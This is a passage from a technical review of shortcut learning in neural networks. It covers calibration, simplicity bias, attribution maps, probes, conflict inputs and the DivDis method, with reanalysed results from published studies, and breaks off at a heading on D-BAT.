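Matton and colleagues also describe a way of removing the shortcut that leaves a model badly calibrated. Another language model rewrites each biography with the other gender. The method then takes a simple average of the model's predictions for the two versions, which in the example is about 64% for both people. They prove that such averages rank biographies exactly as well as the best predictor that ignores gender, but are usually miscalibrated. So a predictor that ignores the shortcut can be miscalibrated even when one that uses it has no calibration error.

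Their theory assumes that every gender occurs with every label. As the correlation becomes perfect, λ(s) grows without limit, and when no negative biography is about a woman, the fraction's denominator is zero. The formula then no longer separates the contribution of gender from that of the relevant content.

Results on chest X-rays also show that models that use shortcuts have no typical level of confidence. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Boland and colleagues in which networks trained on artificially biased images tended to be overconfident. It also cites work by Sourget and colleagues in which models that match images to text did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without, a sign that they were using the drain to detect a collapsed lung. But three of these models, including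 MedCLIP, gave probabilities close to 50%.

Pedersen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's internal features. For collapsed lungs, the final classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 on images with drains and 0.81 on images without. It was overconfident on both groups, but slightly better calibrated on the images with drains. The same encoder therefore produced probabilities near 50% with one method of obtaining predictions and overconfident probabilities with another.

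This data set is far from perfectly confounded. By the recorded labels, about 45% of the 25,596 test images show either a drain without disease or disease without a drain. But the drain labels for healthy patients came from another network, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of those images, three that were labeled as having no drain did contain one. The share of patients with a collapsed lung also rose from 3% in training to 10% in testing, which can disturb calibration whatever features a classifier uses.

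### Calibration error in five language models

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) trained five language models on eight text-classification tasks and concluded that models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tend to rely more on shortcuts. If that were generally true, a good calibration score would be a reason to suspect that a model relies on shortcuts.

To measure shortcut use, they find the three words or word pieces that most influenced each prediction. They also list the words most strongly associated with each label in the data. A prediction counts as relying on a shortcut if the influential words are on the list for the predicted label.

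This procedure detects words and punctuation that predict the label, whether or not the designers want the model to use them. In Bihani and Rayz's example, "This is awesome!" has a positive label, and both "awesome" and the exclamation mark count as shortcuts, even though "awesome" is a good reason to call a review positive. They acknowledge that the word is a more reliable cue than punctuation, and they report the two kinds of cue separately, but their main measure adds them together.

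The claim can be checked against their published results. For each task, the table below gives the range of shortcut use and ECE among the five models. The fourth column gives the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the models are in the same order on both measures and −1 if the order is reversed. If lower ECE goes with more shortcut use, this correlation should be negative. Bihani and Rayz state their finding in terms of a ratio, the F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) divided by the share of predictions that rely on shortcuts. If their finding holds, the rank correlation between this ratio and ECE, given in the last column, should be positive.

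| Task | Predictions relying on shortcuts | ECE | Correlation of ECE with shortcut use | Correlation of ECE with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 51–67% | 0.11–0.22 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 84–89% | 0.44–0.47 | −0.63 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment (tweets) | 73–85% | 0.02–0.09 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hate (tweets) | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 68–79% | 0.03–0.11 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
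| Irony (tweets) | 72–86% | 0.14–0.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| TREC (types of question) | 85–97% | 0.02–0.39 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| AG News (news topics) | 92–97% | 0.01 | none | none |

Only CoLA and SST-2 show much of the predicted relationship in both columns. On TREC, BERT relied on shortcuts most and had by far the worst ECE, which is the opposite of the claim. With five models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it is exactly 1 or −1. Only the TREC correlation is significant, and it has the opposite sign from the one predicted.

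Irony does not fit when judged by shortcut use. It seems to fit when judged by the ratio, but the ratio is misleading here because it also falls when a model is bad at the task. RoBERTa had the lowest ratio on Irony, 0.40, and the lowest ECE, but its F1 score was only about 34, compared with about 65 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa relied on shortcuts slightly more often than RoBERTa and had the highest ECE.

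Some of the ECE values are also hard to believe. On SST-2, all five models had F1 scores of about 90 or more and an ECE of at least 0.44. The models would have to be right more than nine times in ten while being only about 50% confident on average, which is unusual for a trained language model. The calculation may have used the probability of the positive label as the confidence even when the model predicted the negative label. A model that correctly gave a negative review a 1% probability of being positive would then count as 1% confident and right. With half the reviews negative, this mistake alone would produce an ECE of nearly 0.5. If so, the figures for the other tasks with two labels would be wrong too.

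The results do support the weaker claim that a model can have a low ECE while relying heavily on words that the method counts as shortcuts. On AG News, all five models had an ECE of 0.01, and more than 90% of their predictions relied on such words. One would expect this from the theorem that any feature yields a calibrated predictor.

The study provides little evidence about perfect confounding, because nobody measured how often the shortcut words and the intended features disagree. They clearly disagree sometimes, since the ordinary test data included at least one conflict input. One model classified the TREC question "What do bats eat?" as asking for a description instead of a thing, apparently because of a word more typical of description questions.

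### Surnames and invented facts

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength of a spurious correlation to study hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Many detection methods assume that a model is less confident when it makes something up, so they could fail if a shortcut makes the model confident in a false statement.

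The researchers generated biographies of 20,000 fictional people, each with a birth city, university, employer and other details. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the detail linked to it; otherwise, the researchers chose the detail at random. They trained small language models on 10,000 of these people, then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 new people, created by changing middle names. A detector had to use a model's confidence or internal activity to tell remembered answers from invented ones.

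Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but all of them got worse as ρ increased, and most performed poorly at 0.9. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the biographies.

Even at ρ = 0.9, surname and birthplace are not perfectly confounded. Nearly 1,000 of the 10,000 people in training have a birthplace that does not match their surname. A model can answer questions about those people correctly only by remembering them individually.

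The model's confidence may also be justified. Someone who had read all the biographies at ρ = 0.9 and then met a new person from the same population could reasonably be about 90% sure of that person's birthplace. The experiment counts every answer about an invented person as a hallucination because that person has no birthplace. It shows that a model can be equally confident when it remembers a fact and when it guesses from a surname, so we cannot tell from its confidence which it did.

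A theorem by Wang and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. They place inputs on a sphere and label them +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, 99% of the labels are +1, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In another part, the labels are random and the average is 0. Under certain technical assumptions, they prove that, with enough data, a standard method of fitting a curve through all the training points will output values close to 0.98 for new points in the first part. A detector that flags outputs below a threshold such as 0.9 will miss these points. The threshold would work for a method that only memorised the training points, but that method would learn nothing about new ones.

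Training the models to say "I don't know" did not solve the problem. As ρ increased, models with 100 million to one billion parameters refused fewer questions about unknown people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models also correctly answered fewer questions about people they did know. Nearly all of that loss came from refusing to answer, so the models were confusing known and unknown people in both directions.

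Wang and colleagues then tested four much larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on short factual questions. They could not control the training data, so they measured how often the subjects of the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In one case, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By their measure, the wrong answer appears in the same articles as the term "computer scientist" about eight times as often as the right one.

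When the question and the model's answer appeared together more often, the models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently. Hallucinations also became harder to detect in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two models whose internal probabilities the researchers could examine, and most detectors did little better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment with surnames. Names often appear together because a true fact connects them, as with a country and its capital, so the overlap measures useful associations as well as spurious ones. We also cannot tell from Wikipedia how often the two disagreed in a model's training data.

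### Recalibrated X-ray models on new data

Teams often correct a miscalibrated model with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every output by a single number T. A T above 1 moves the outputs towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Teams choose T to best fit held-out data, normally from the training distribution.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested how well such a correction works on other data. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). Using CheXpert, they chose a temperature for each network and condition, then applied it to X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR before and after scaling.

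| Network and condition | T | Average confidence on errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.833 → 0.864 | 0.022 → 0.028 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.721 → 0.764 | 0.181 → 0.181 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.791 → 0.819 | 0.049 → 0.046 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.702 → 0.741 | 0.100 → 0.105 |

Scaling hardly changed the ECE, but it made the networks more confident in their mistakes in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues argue that reports on medical models should include how confident the models are when they are wrong, because a confident mistake is more likely to mislead a doctor.

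The four increases, however, all follow from the networks being underconfident on the CheXpert validation images, so they are not independent findings. Because of that underconfidence, all four temperatures were below 1, and any such temperature makes every prediction more confident. With T = 0.746, for example, a confidence of 80% becomes 87%. Scaling never moves an output across 50%, so the networks make the same mistakes as before, with more confidence in each one. Temperatures above 1 would have lowered confidence on errors in all four settings.

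That finding rests on only 202 validation images, of which about 3.5%, or seven, showed a pneumothorax. The researchers used these images both to choose the best version of each network and to report its performance on CheXpert, so the reported performance is probably somewhat too high.

The small sample also weakens their claim that the better network on CheXpert was the worse one on MIMIC-CXR. For pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 had a higher area under the curve than ResNet-50 on CheXpert (0.935 against 0.914) but a lower one on MIMIC-CXR (0.810 against 0.836). The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, and on CheXpert the interval for ResNet-50 runs from 0.809 to 0.989. The ranking may really differ between the two datasets, but the CheXpert result could easily be due to chance.

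Zhang and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 had learned a shortcut. Heat maps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 new images where the model confidently and correctly detected a pneumothorax, and in all eight of its confident false positives. The researchers did not measure how often this location coincided with the disease in the training data, so we don't know how strongly the two were confounded. The two X-ray collections also differ in their patients and labels, and either difference could affect calibration even without a shortcut.

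Their results for ResNet-50 still show that calibration on one distribution can be a poor predictor of calibration on another. Before scaling, the model's ECE on CheXpert was 0.080 for pneumothorax and 0.100 for pleural effusion, a small difference for a sample of 202 images. On MIMIC-CXR, its ECE fell to 0.022 for pneumothorax and rose to 0.181 for pleural effusion.

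## Whether other evidence from training can identify the concept

Besides its in-distribution scores, a team that has trained a network on the HAPPY and SAD photographs can examine the network's confidence before any recalibration, how its predictions developed during training, and its weights and activations. Some of this evidence can show whether the network learned expression or text, but most ways of using it require knowledge that the photographs do not supply.

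### Confidence as a clue

A network that finds an easy feature may become more confident than one that finds a hard feature. Suppose the team has already examined many networks trained on similar photographs and knows which feature each one uses. Of the networks that read the text, 80% have an average confidence above 99%, compared with 20% of those that read the face. The team then trains a new network, considers the two features equally likely, and finds an average confidence of 99.5%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the network reads the text is now

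(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If the average confidence had been below 99%, the probability that the classifier learned text would have fallen to 20%. A team that initially gave text a 10% chance would raise that to 31% after seeing the high confidence.

Correcting the output maps gives networks that read the text and networks that read the face the same confidence, so confidence no longer changes the odds between them. For networks that use only one of these two-valued features, any clue that confidence gives about which one they use therefore comes from miscalibration.

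Some evidence links easy features to higher confidence. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten Japanese characters, with and without a white patch whose position indicated the correct answer. The average log loss was 0.0024 with the patch and 0.0585 without it. For networks detecting collapsed lungs, the loss was 0.117 when every sick patient had a chest drain and 0.232 when none did. But each comparison uses two different data sets, and the team needs to compare networks that learned different features from the same data. Log loss also depends on accuracy as well as confidence.

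High confidence is also different from a large input margin, where the margin is the distance an input must move before the prediction changes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, prove that a certain kind of small network relies almost entirely on a simple feature even when a more complex one has a much larger margin. So the claim that easier features give larger margins is at best true of margins in the outputs.

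The calculation also depends on knowing which concept each earlier network learned. To establish that a network uses the words, someone must have tested it on inputs where the face and words conflict, or examined its internals. The team could instead train a network on faces without words, which would have to use the face, but its confidence might not match that of a network that learned to use the face with words present.

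### Which feature a network learns first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules before complex ones, and often to stop there. Shah and colleagues tested it with perfectly confounded images, each showing either a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Networks of four designs reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images had essentially no effect on the networks' scores, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

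A theorem in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why one feature contributes more than another early in training. At that stage, the paper's two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its correlation with the label times the square of its strength in the input. Perfectly confounded features have equal correlations with the label, so only their strengths matter. If the text signal is three times as strong as the expression signal, it contributes nine times as much.

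The text tends to keep its lead over the face because a network learns from its errors. Under the log loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the log-odds is the gap between the output and the label. For a positive example, an output of 0.5 gives a gradient of size 0.5. Once the network has learned to use the text and its output reaches 0.99, the size falls to 0.01, so there is little error left to drive learning about the face.

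Researchers can sometimes predict before training which of the two concepts a classifier will learn. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. The researchers had found the same order in untrained networks by testing how well a simple classifier could recover each feature from the networks' internal activity.

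Murali and colleagues show how much the outcome depends on relative difficulty. They stacked two small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly, and treated the bottom one as the intended feature. After training, they blanked out the top picture.

| Top picture | Bottom picture | Easier picture | Validation accuracy | Accuracy with top blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Clothing | Bottom | 99.12% | 98.95% |
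| Digits | Clothing | Top | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Vehicles | Japanese characters | Bottom | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits | Japanese characters | Top | 99.97% | 50.48% |

All four validation scores are about 99% or higher, but two of the networks do no better than chance without the top picture. How hard a feature is to learn also depends on the network. In another example, a white patch appears in the left corner of even digits and the right corner of odd ones. A standard network learns the patch's position, but a network that ignores the location of each piece of the image cannot use this cue.

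More data can shift a network to a more complex feature, but only if the simple one makes mistakes that the complex one avoids. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) compares learning to sending the labels in a compressed message, which must describe both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but the whole message is shorter if the labels then need fewer bits by a larger amount. Suppose a rule for faces takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule for text, 10% of labels are wrong, and the features disagree on 0.1% of photographs. If both rules give outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the face rule shortens the message by about 2.5 bits for each photograph where the features disagree, or 0.0025 bits per photograph overall. It becomes the better choice after about 3.9 million photographs. If the features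 never disagree, the text rule gives the shorter message however many photographs there are.

Experiments with imperfect confounding are consistent with this. In *Bias in Motion* (2024), a model first aligned with a spurious feature that was right for 90% of examples, then moved almost completely to the core feature (the one that determines the label). *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports that networks given unlimited fresh examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious one agreed with it 99% of the time. Longer training on the photographs would not push a classifier toward either concept in this way, because the two concepts agree on every photograph.

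### Methods that use the training history

Many methods use simplicity bias to find the examples on which a shortcut fails. Yang and colleagues describe several. One trains a network for a while, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round of training. Another divides the data into groups so that the link between features and label differs as much as possible from group to group. Their own method clusters the network's outputs in the first few rounds of training and samples more from the small clusters. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) alters each training image slightly after training and records whether the predicted label changes.

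These methods all search for minority examples, which in the photographs would be conflict inputs. A perfectly confounded training set contains none. A method might still return a group of photographs, such as blurred ones, but giving them more weight would not favour expression over text.

The methods can fail even when minority examples exist, because speed of learning is an unreliable sign of a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues built a task in which networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time, and found that methods that rely on one being learned clearly before the other could fail completely. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a network at first learned to classify birds by their background more slowly than it learned the true labels.

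Murali and colleagues use a measure that does not require minority examples. At each layer of a network, they predict an image's label from the training images with the most similar internal activity. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction stops changing, so easy images have a low depth. For the Japanese characters, the average depth was 5.25 without the white patch and 1.06 with it. The patch was perfectly confounded with the character, and the network trained on the patched images scored about 8% on characters without patches.

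The method also worked on real X-rays. In a network for detecting collapsed lungs, the predictions for many images were settled at layers 4 and 40, and this pattern was visible after one pass through the data. Heat maps of those layers highlighted chest drains and irrelevant marks. The finished network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

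A low depth shows that the network found something easy, which is suspicious only if the task should be hard. Murali and colleagues could expect a hard task because radiologists find collapsed lungs difficult to diagnose. For the photographs, the team would need to know the typical depth for reading a face and for reading a word. If both are easy for the network, depth cannot distinguish them.

### Input gradients and attribution maps

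An input gradient measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. It can distinguish two classifiers that agree on every training photograph, because it depends on how the output would change just outside the training distribution.

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, *u* for the expression and *v* for the text, and *u* = *v* in every training photograph. One classifier has log-odds 4*u* and the other has log-odds 4*v*, so their outputs are identical in training. Their gradients with respect to (*u*, *v*) are (4, 0) and (0, 4). If *u* and *v* both rise by a small amount *d*, both classifiers' log-odds rise by 4*d*. Outputs on the support can show only this combined effect. If *v* alone rises by *d*, the first classifier's log-odds stay the same and the second's rise by 4*d*. Calculating the gradient is like testing the classifier on an input where *u* and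 *v* differ slightly, without anyone having to make the picture.

Two problems limit this evidence. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a network's answer may stay the same after a slight change to the letters yet switch when HAPPY becomes SAD. Also, most small changes to an image's pixels look like noise and would never occur in a natural photograph. Teney and colleagues point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that two models can have perpendicular gradients and still give the same prediction for every natural image. They therefore penalise gradients that point away from natural images. They identify these directions using unlabelled images, ideally including the kinds the model will be used on.

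An attribution map, often computed from gradients, shows how much each pixel mattered to an output. If the map for a smiling face highlights only the letters, the network probably uses the text. These maps work best when the two features are in different parts of the image. They would be much less helpful for the breast scans, where the scanner's field strength might affect the whole image.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested such maps on networks whose shortcuts they already knew. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of one category, so that networks learned to rely on that feature. They also trained normal networks that relied on none of these features. The table shows how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is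 a perfect match.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On the X-rays, they matched the ideal map somewhat better for the networks that used the tag. On the dogs, the match hardly differed, and the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the network that ignored the tag. A person who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude that a network used it when it did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

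Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When people were not warned about possible shortcuts, they gave a network that relied on one a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three explanation methods. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two methods. TCAV measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, so a user must already suspect the text before TCAV can test whether the network relies on it.

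*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and evaluates these methods by comparing explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. This comparison is a fair test of a method, but a team with only one trained network cannot make it.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) describes a system that looks for recurring sounds in the explanations of a classifier's decisions. In its tests, networks learned four of five planted spurious sounds as shortcuts. The system clearly identified three of the four, described the other (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Five planted sounds are too few to establish how often it would miss one.

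### Probes and changes inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict the text accurately, the network has encoded information about the text, but it may not use that information for its output. Hermann and Lampinen could often partly recover the feature that a network had not preferred. Qiu and colleagues found that networks kept the spurious feature in their internal activity after learning the core one.

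Perfect confounding also affects the probe. On the training photographs, the labels for expression and for text are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. To separate the two, the team needs photographs in which expression and text vary independently. Even then, high accuracy can mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes had detected the format of the task.

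Researchers test whether a network uses what it encodes by changing its internal activity and checking whether the output changes. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) did this with a language model that had inferred how expert its conversation partner was. A probe could read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but altering the activity there had no effect on the output. The same alteration began to affect the output only near layer 36. The experiment covered one model and 28 basic conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects and found that middle-layer activity at the objects' positions affected the count, although probes could barely read the count from it. Probes could read the count from the same positions in the final layers, but changing the activity there had no effect.

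The team could try this on the photographs by taking a smiling face marked HAPPY and, while the network processes it, replacing only the activity that carries the text with activity from a photograph marked SAD. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the network uses the text. No training photograph produces this mixture of activity, so the replacement creates a conflict input inside the network. However, it is hard to find activity that carries the text and not the expression. In the early layers, the team can use position to find it, because activity there still corresponds to parts of the image, but later layers combine information from the whole image.

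A shortcut is also unlikely to be confined to one part of a network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how different layers contribute to a shortcut by training some on clean data and others on data with a spurious feature. For example, suppose a network trained on clean data misclassifies 10% of clean test images, and one trained with the shortcut misclassifies 40%. If retraining the second network's final layers on clean data reduces its error rate to 22%, those layers account for 18 of the 30 points of difference. The other 12 come from earlier layers that no longer provide the information the final layers need.

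In their experiments, no single block of layers explained the whole effect. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while deeper layers mostly lost information about the core one. The pattern varied between data sets and network designs, so findings about the layers of one network may not apply to another. The method also requires clean data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label, and a team with only the original photographs does not have such data.

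### From the adopted concept to the intended one

Changing one feature's signal inside the network gives the most direct evidence of which concept the classifier learned, because it tests whether the output depends on that signal. Gradients do the same for very small changes. Confidence and prediction depth can only make one concept more or less likely, by an amount that depends on what the team knows about other networks. An attribution map can suggest what to test, but the results on dogs are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

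None of this evidence shows which concept the team intended. For example, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI agent to inspect features inside a chest X-ray model and score each from 0, for clear evidence of a collapsed lung, to 10, for a clearly spurious cue. The agent sees the five training images on which a feature is most active, with the relevant areas highlighted. But it is also told that the classifier is meant to detect collapsed lungs, and that external hardware and patient positioning count as spurious. If a hospital wanted the same network to find patients with chest drains, the agent would need different instructions, and a feature that responds to drains should then score close to 0.

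## Inputs on which the two features conflict

A photograph of a smiling face marked SAD distinguishes f_c from f_s without a label, because f_c gives it 0.9 and f_s gives it 0.1. If someone who knows the project's purpose labels it 1, the team also learns that expression is the intended concept. Training photographs cannot distinguish the two functions or show which concept is intended, because the expression and the word always match in them.

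### How many conflict inputs the team needs

A single label may be wrong. If annotators mislabel 10% of photographs, a label of 1 on a smiling face marked SAD is nine times as likely when labels follow expression as when they follow text. A team that started from even odds would then be 90% sure that expression is the intended concept. A second label that agreed would raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%, provided the errors are independent. A team that kept collecting labels until one concept led by two would need about 2.4 labels on average. If annotators mislabelled 30% of photographs, the team would need a lead of four labels to be more than 95% sure, which would take about nine labels on average.

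A network that uses expression but recognises only 95% of smiles will sometimes give a low output for a smiling face marked SAD, so the team should test several such photographs.

With more than two candidate features, one conflict input may not distinguish them all. A smiling face marked SAD separates the corners of the mouth and the narrowing of the eyes from the letter H and the number of letters, but it doesn't separate the features in each pair from each other. A second photograph could show a face with raised mouth corners and wide eyes above the word HAT. A classifier that uses the mouth or the letter H would output 1, and one that uses the eyes or the number of letters would output 0. Each well-chosen photograph can halve the list, so as few as eight photographs could be enough for 256 candidates. If each photograph separated only one feature from the others, the team might need 255.

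A classifier may also combine the features. These four rules all fit every training photograph:

| Rule for outputting 1 | Smiling, SAD | Unsmiling, HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| The face is smiling | 1 | 0 |
| The text is HAPPY | 0 | 1 |
| Either is true | 1 | 1 |
| Both are true | 0 | 0 |

A team needs to test both kinds of conflict input, because if it tested only smiling faces marked SAD, it could mistake the third rule for the first. Other mixtures take more testing. If a network follows the text when the letters are large and the face when they are small, the team has to estimate how often it follows each. With 100 conflict inputs, an estimate near 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

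### Asking about inputs that leave a classifier unsure

So far the team has known to worry about text. A team that hadn't thought of it would not have written SAD on a smiling face. But it may have a large pool of unlabelled photographs from the place where it will use the classifier, and some of them may be conflict inputs. In active learning, a program chooses which inputs a person should label, often the ones on which the classifier is least confident.

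Ranking the pool by confidence can miss the conflict inputs, because f_s gives a smiling face marked SAD an output of 0.1, the same as it gives an ordinary training photograph marked SAD. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar failure with points on a plane. One coordinate determines the label and the other is strongly correlated with it. The correlation tilts the line the classifier learns, so there is a large region where the classifier is confident and wrong. The program requests labels for points near the line, many of which the classifier already gets right, rather than for points in that region.

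In their example, the uncertain strip around the line runs through the two regions where the features conflict, so conflict inputs are more uncertain on average, even though many individual ones are not. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues therefore average the uncertainty over all images from one source, such as a camera or a country, and request labels from the most uncertain sources. This gave higher accuracy in the worst group than standard active learning. But the method relies on the classifier using both features to some extent, because f_s would be equally confident about every source.

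Another approach is to compare several classifiers. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes CAL, an algorithm from 1994 that requests a label only when two rules that fit all the labels so far disagree about an input. If the rules are f_c and f_s, CAL requests labels only for conflict inputs. A neural network can represent too many rules to compare, so later methods train a few classifiers to disagree.

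### DivDis

The method that Lee and colleagues propose is called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It uses one network with several heads, which are final layers that each make their own prediction from the same internal features. It works as follows:

1. Each head learns to predict the training labels.
2. The heads also make predictions for the unlabelled pool. A penalty applies to the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other.
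3. An optional second penalty keeps each head's share of positive predictions near a chosen value, so that a head cannot give the whole pool the same label.
4. The program ranks the pool by how far apart the heads' outputs are. A person labels the top few inputs, and the team keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

Steps 1 to 3 happen together, by minimising

Σ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂ Σ R(f_i),

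where L is the training loss of a head, I is the mutual information between two different heads, R is the second penalty, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Suppose all four kinds of photograph are equally common in the pool. Expression and text are then independent, so the predictions of a head that uses expression and a head that uses text have zero mutual information. If both heads use the text, their predictions have the maximum mutual information, ln 2 or about 0.69. The value is the same if one of those heads reverses its answers, because each prediction still determines the other. The penalty therefore discourages a head from disagreeing with another simply by reversing the other's answers.

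Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on completely correlated versions of standard datasets, which they made by deleting every conflict input from the training data. In Waterbirds, for example, each image shows a waterbird or a landbird on a background of water or land. The training data for the altered version, Waterbirds-CC, includes only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that a classifier must label as entailment, contradiction or neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

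| Dataset | Intended feature | Shortcut | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
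| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six datasets. On CelebA-CC-3 it did worse than standard training, perhaps because wavy hair is easy for networks to learn and they would have used it anyway.

An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached only 34.8% on Waterbirds-CC. Using labels to pick the better of two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, so the labels helped little when neither network had learned to recognise the birds. Most of the gain came from training the heads to disagree.

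With 4 labelled images from the new distribution, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. One of these added the labelled images to the training data, and the other retrained only the last layer of a network on them. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because only DivDis used the unlabelled pool. That pool was the original Waterbirds validation set, in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so it contained many conflict inputs.

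A bound from Lee and colleagues gives the number of randomly chosen labels that are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, the labels are clean, and there is one head for expression and one for text. Then Δ is 0.5, and 95% certainty takes 36 labels according to the formula. With 20 heads and the same gap, it would take 54. The bound is cautious. Half of the photographs in this pool are conflict inputs, and any one of them settles the choice, so five random labels are enough about 97% of the time. If the program picks the photograph on which the heads disagree most, one label is enough. In an experiment with images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, one label did suffice when DivDis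 chose the image.

DivDis worked less well with four confounded features. Lee and colleagues used images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, the best accuracy for each feature was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for objects, compared with 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% when training on each feature separately. No head learned much about the objects, so using labels to choose among the heads could not have helped a team that wanted to classify objects.

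### D-BAT

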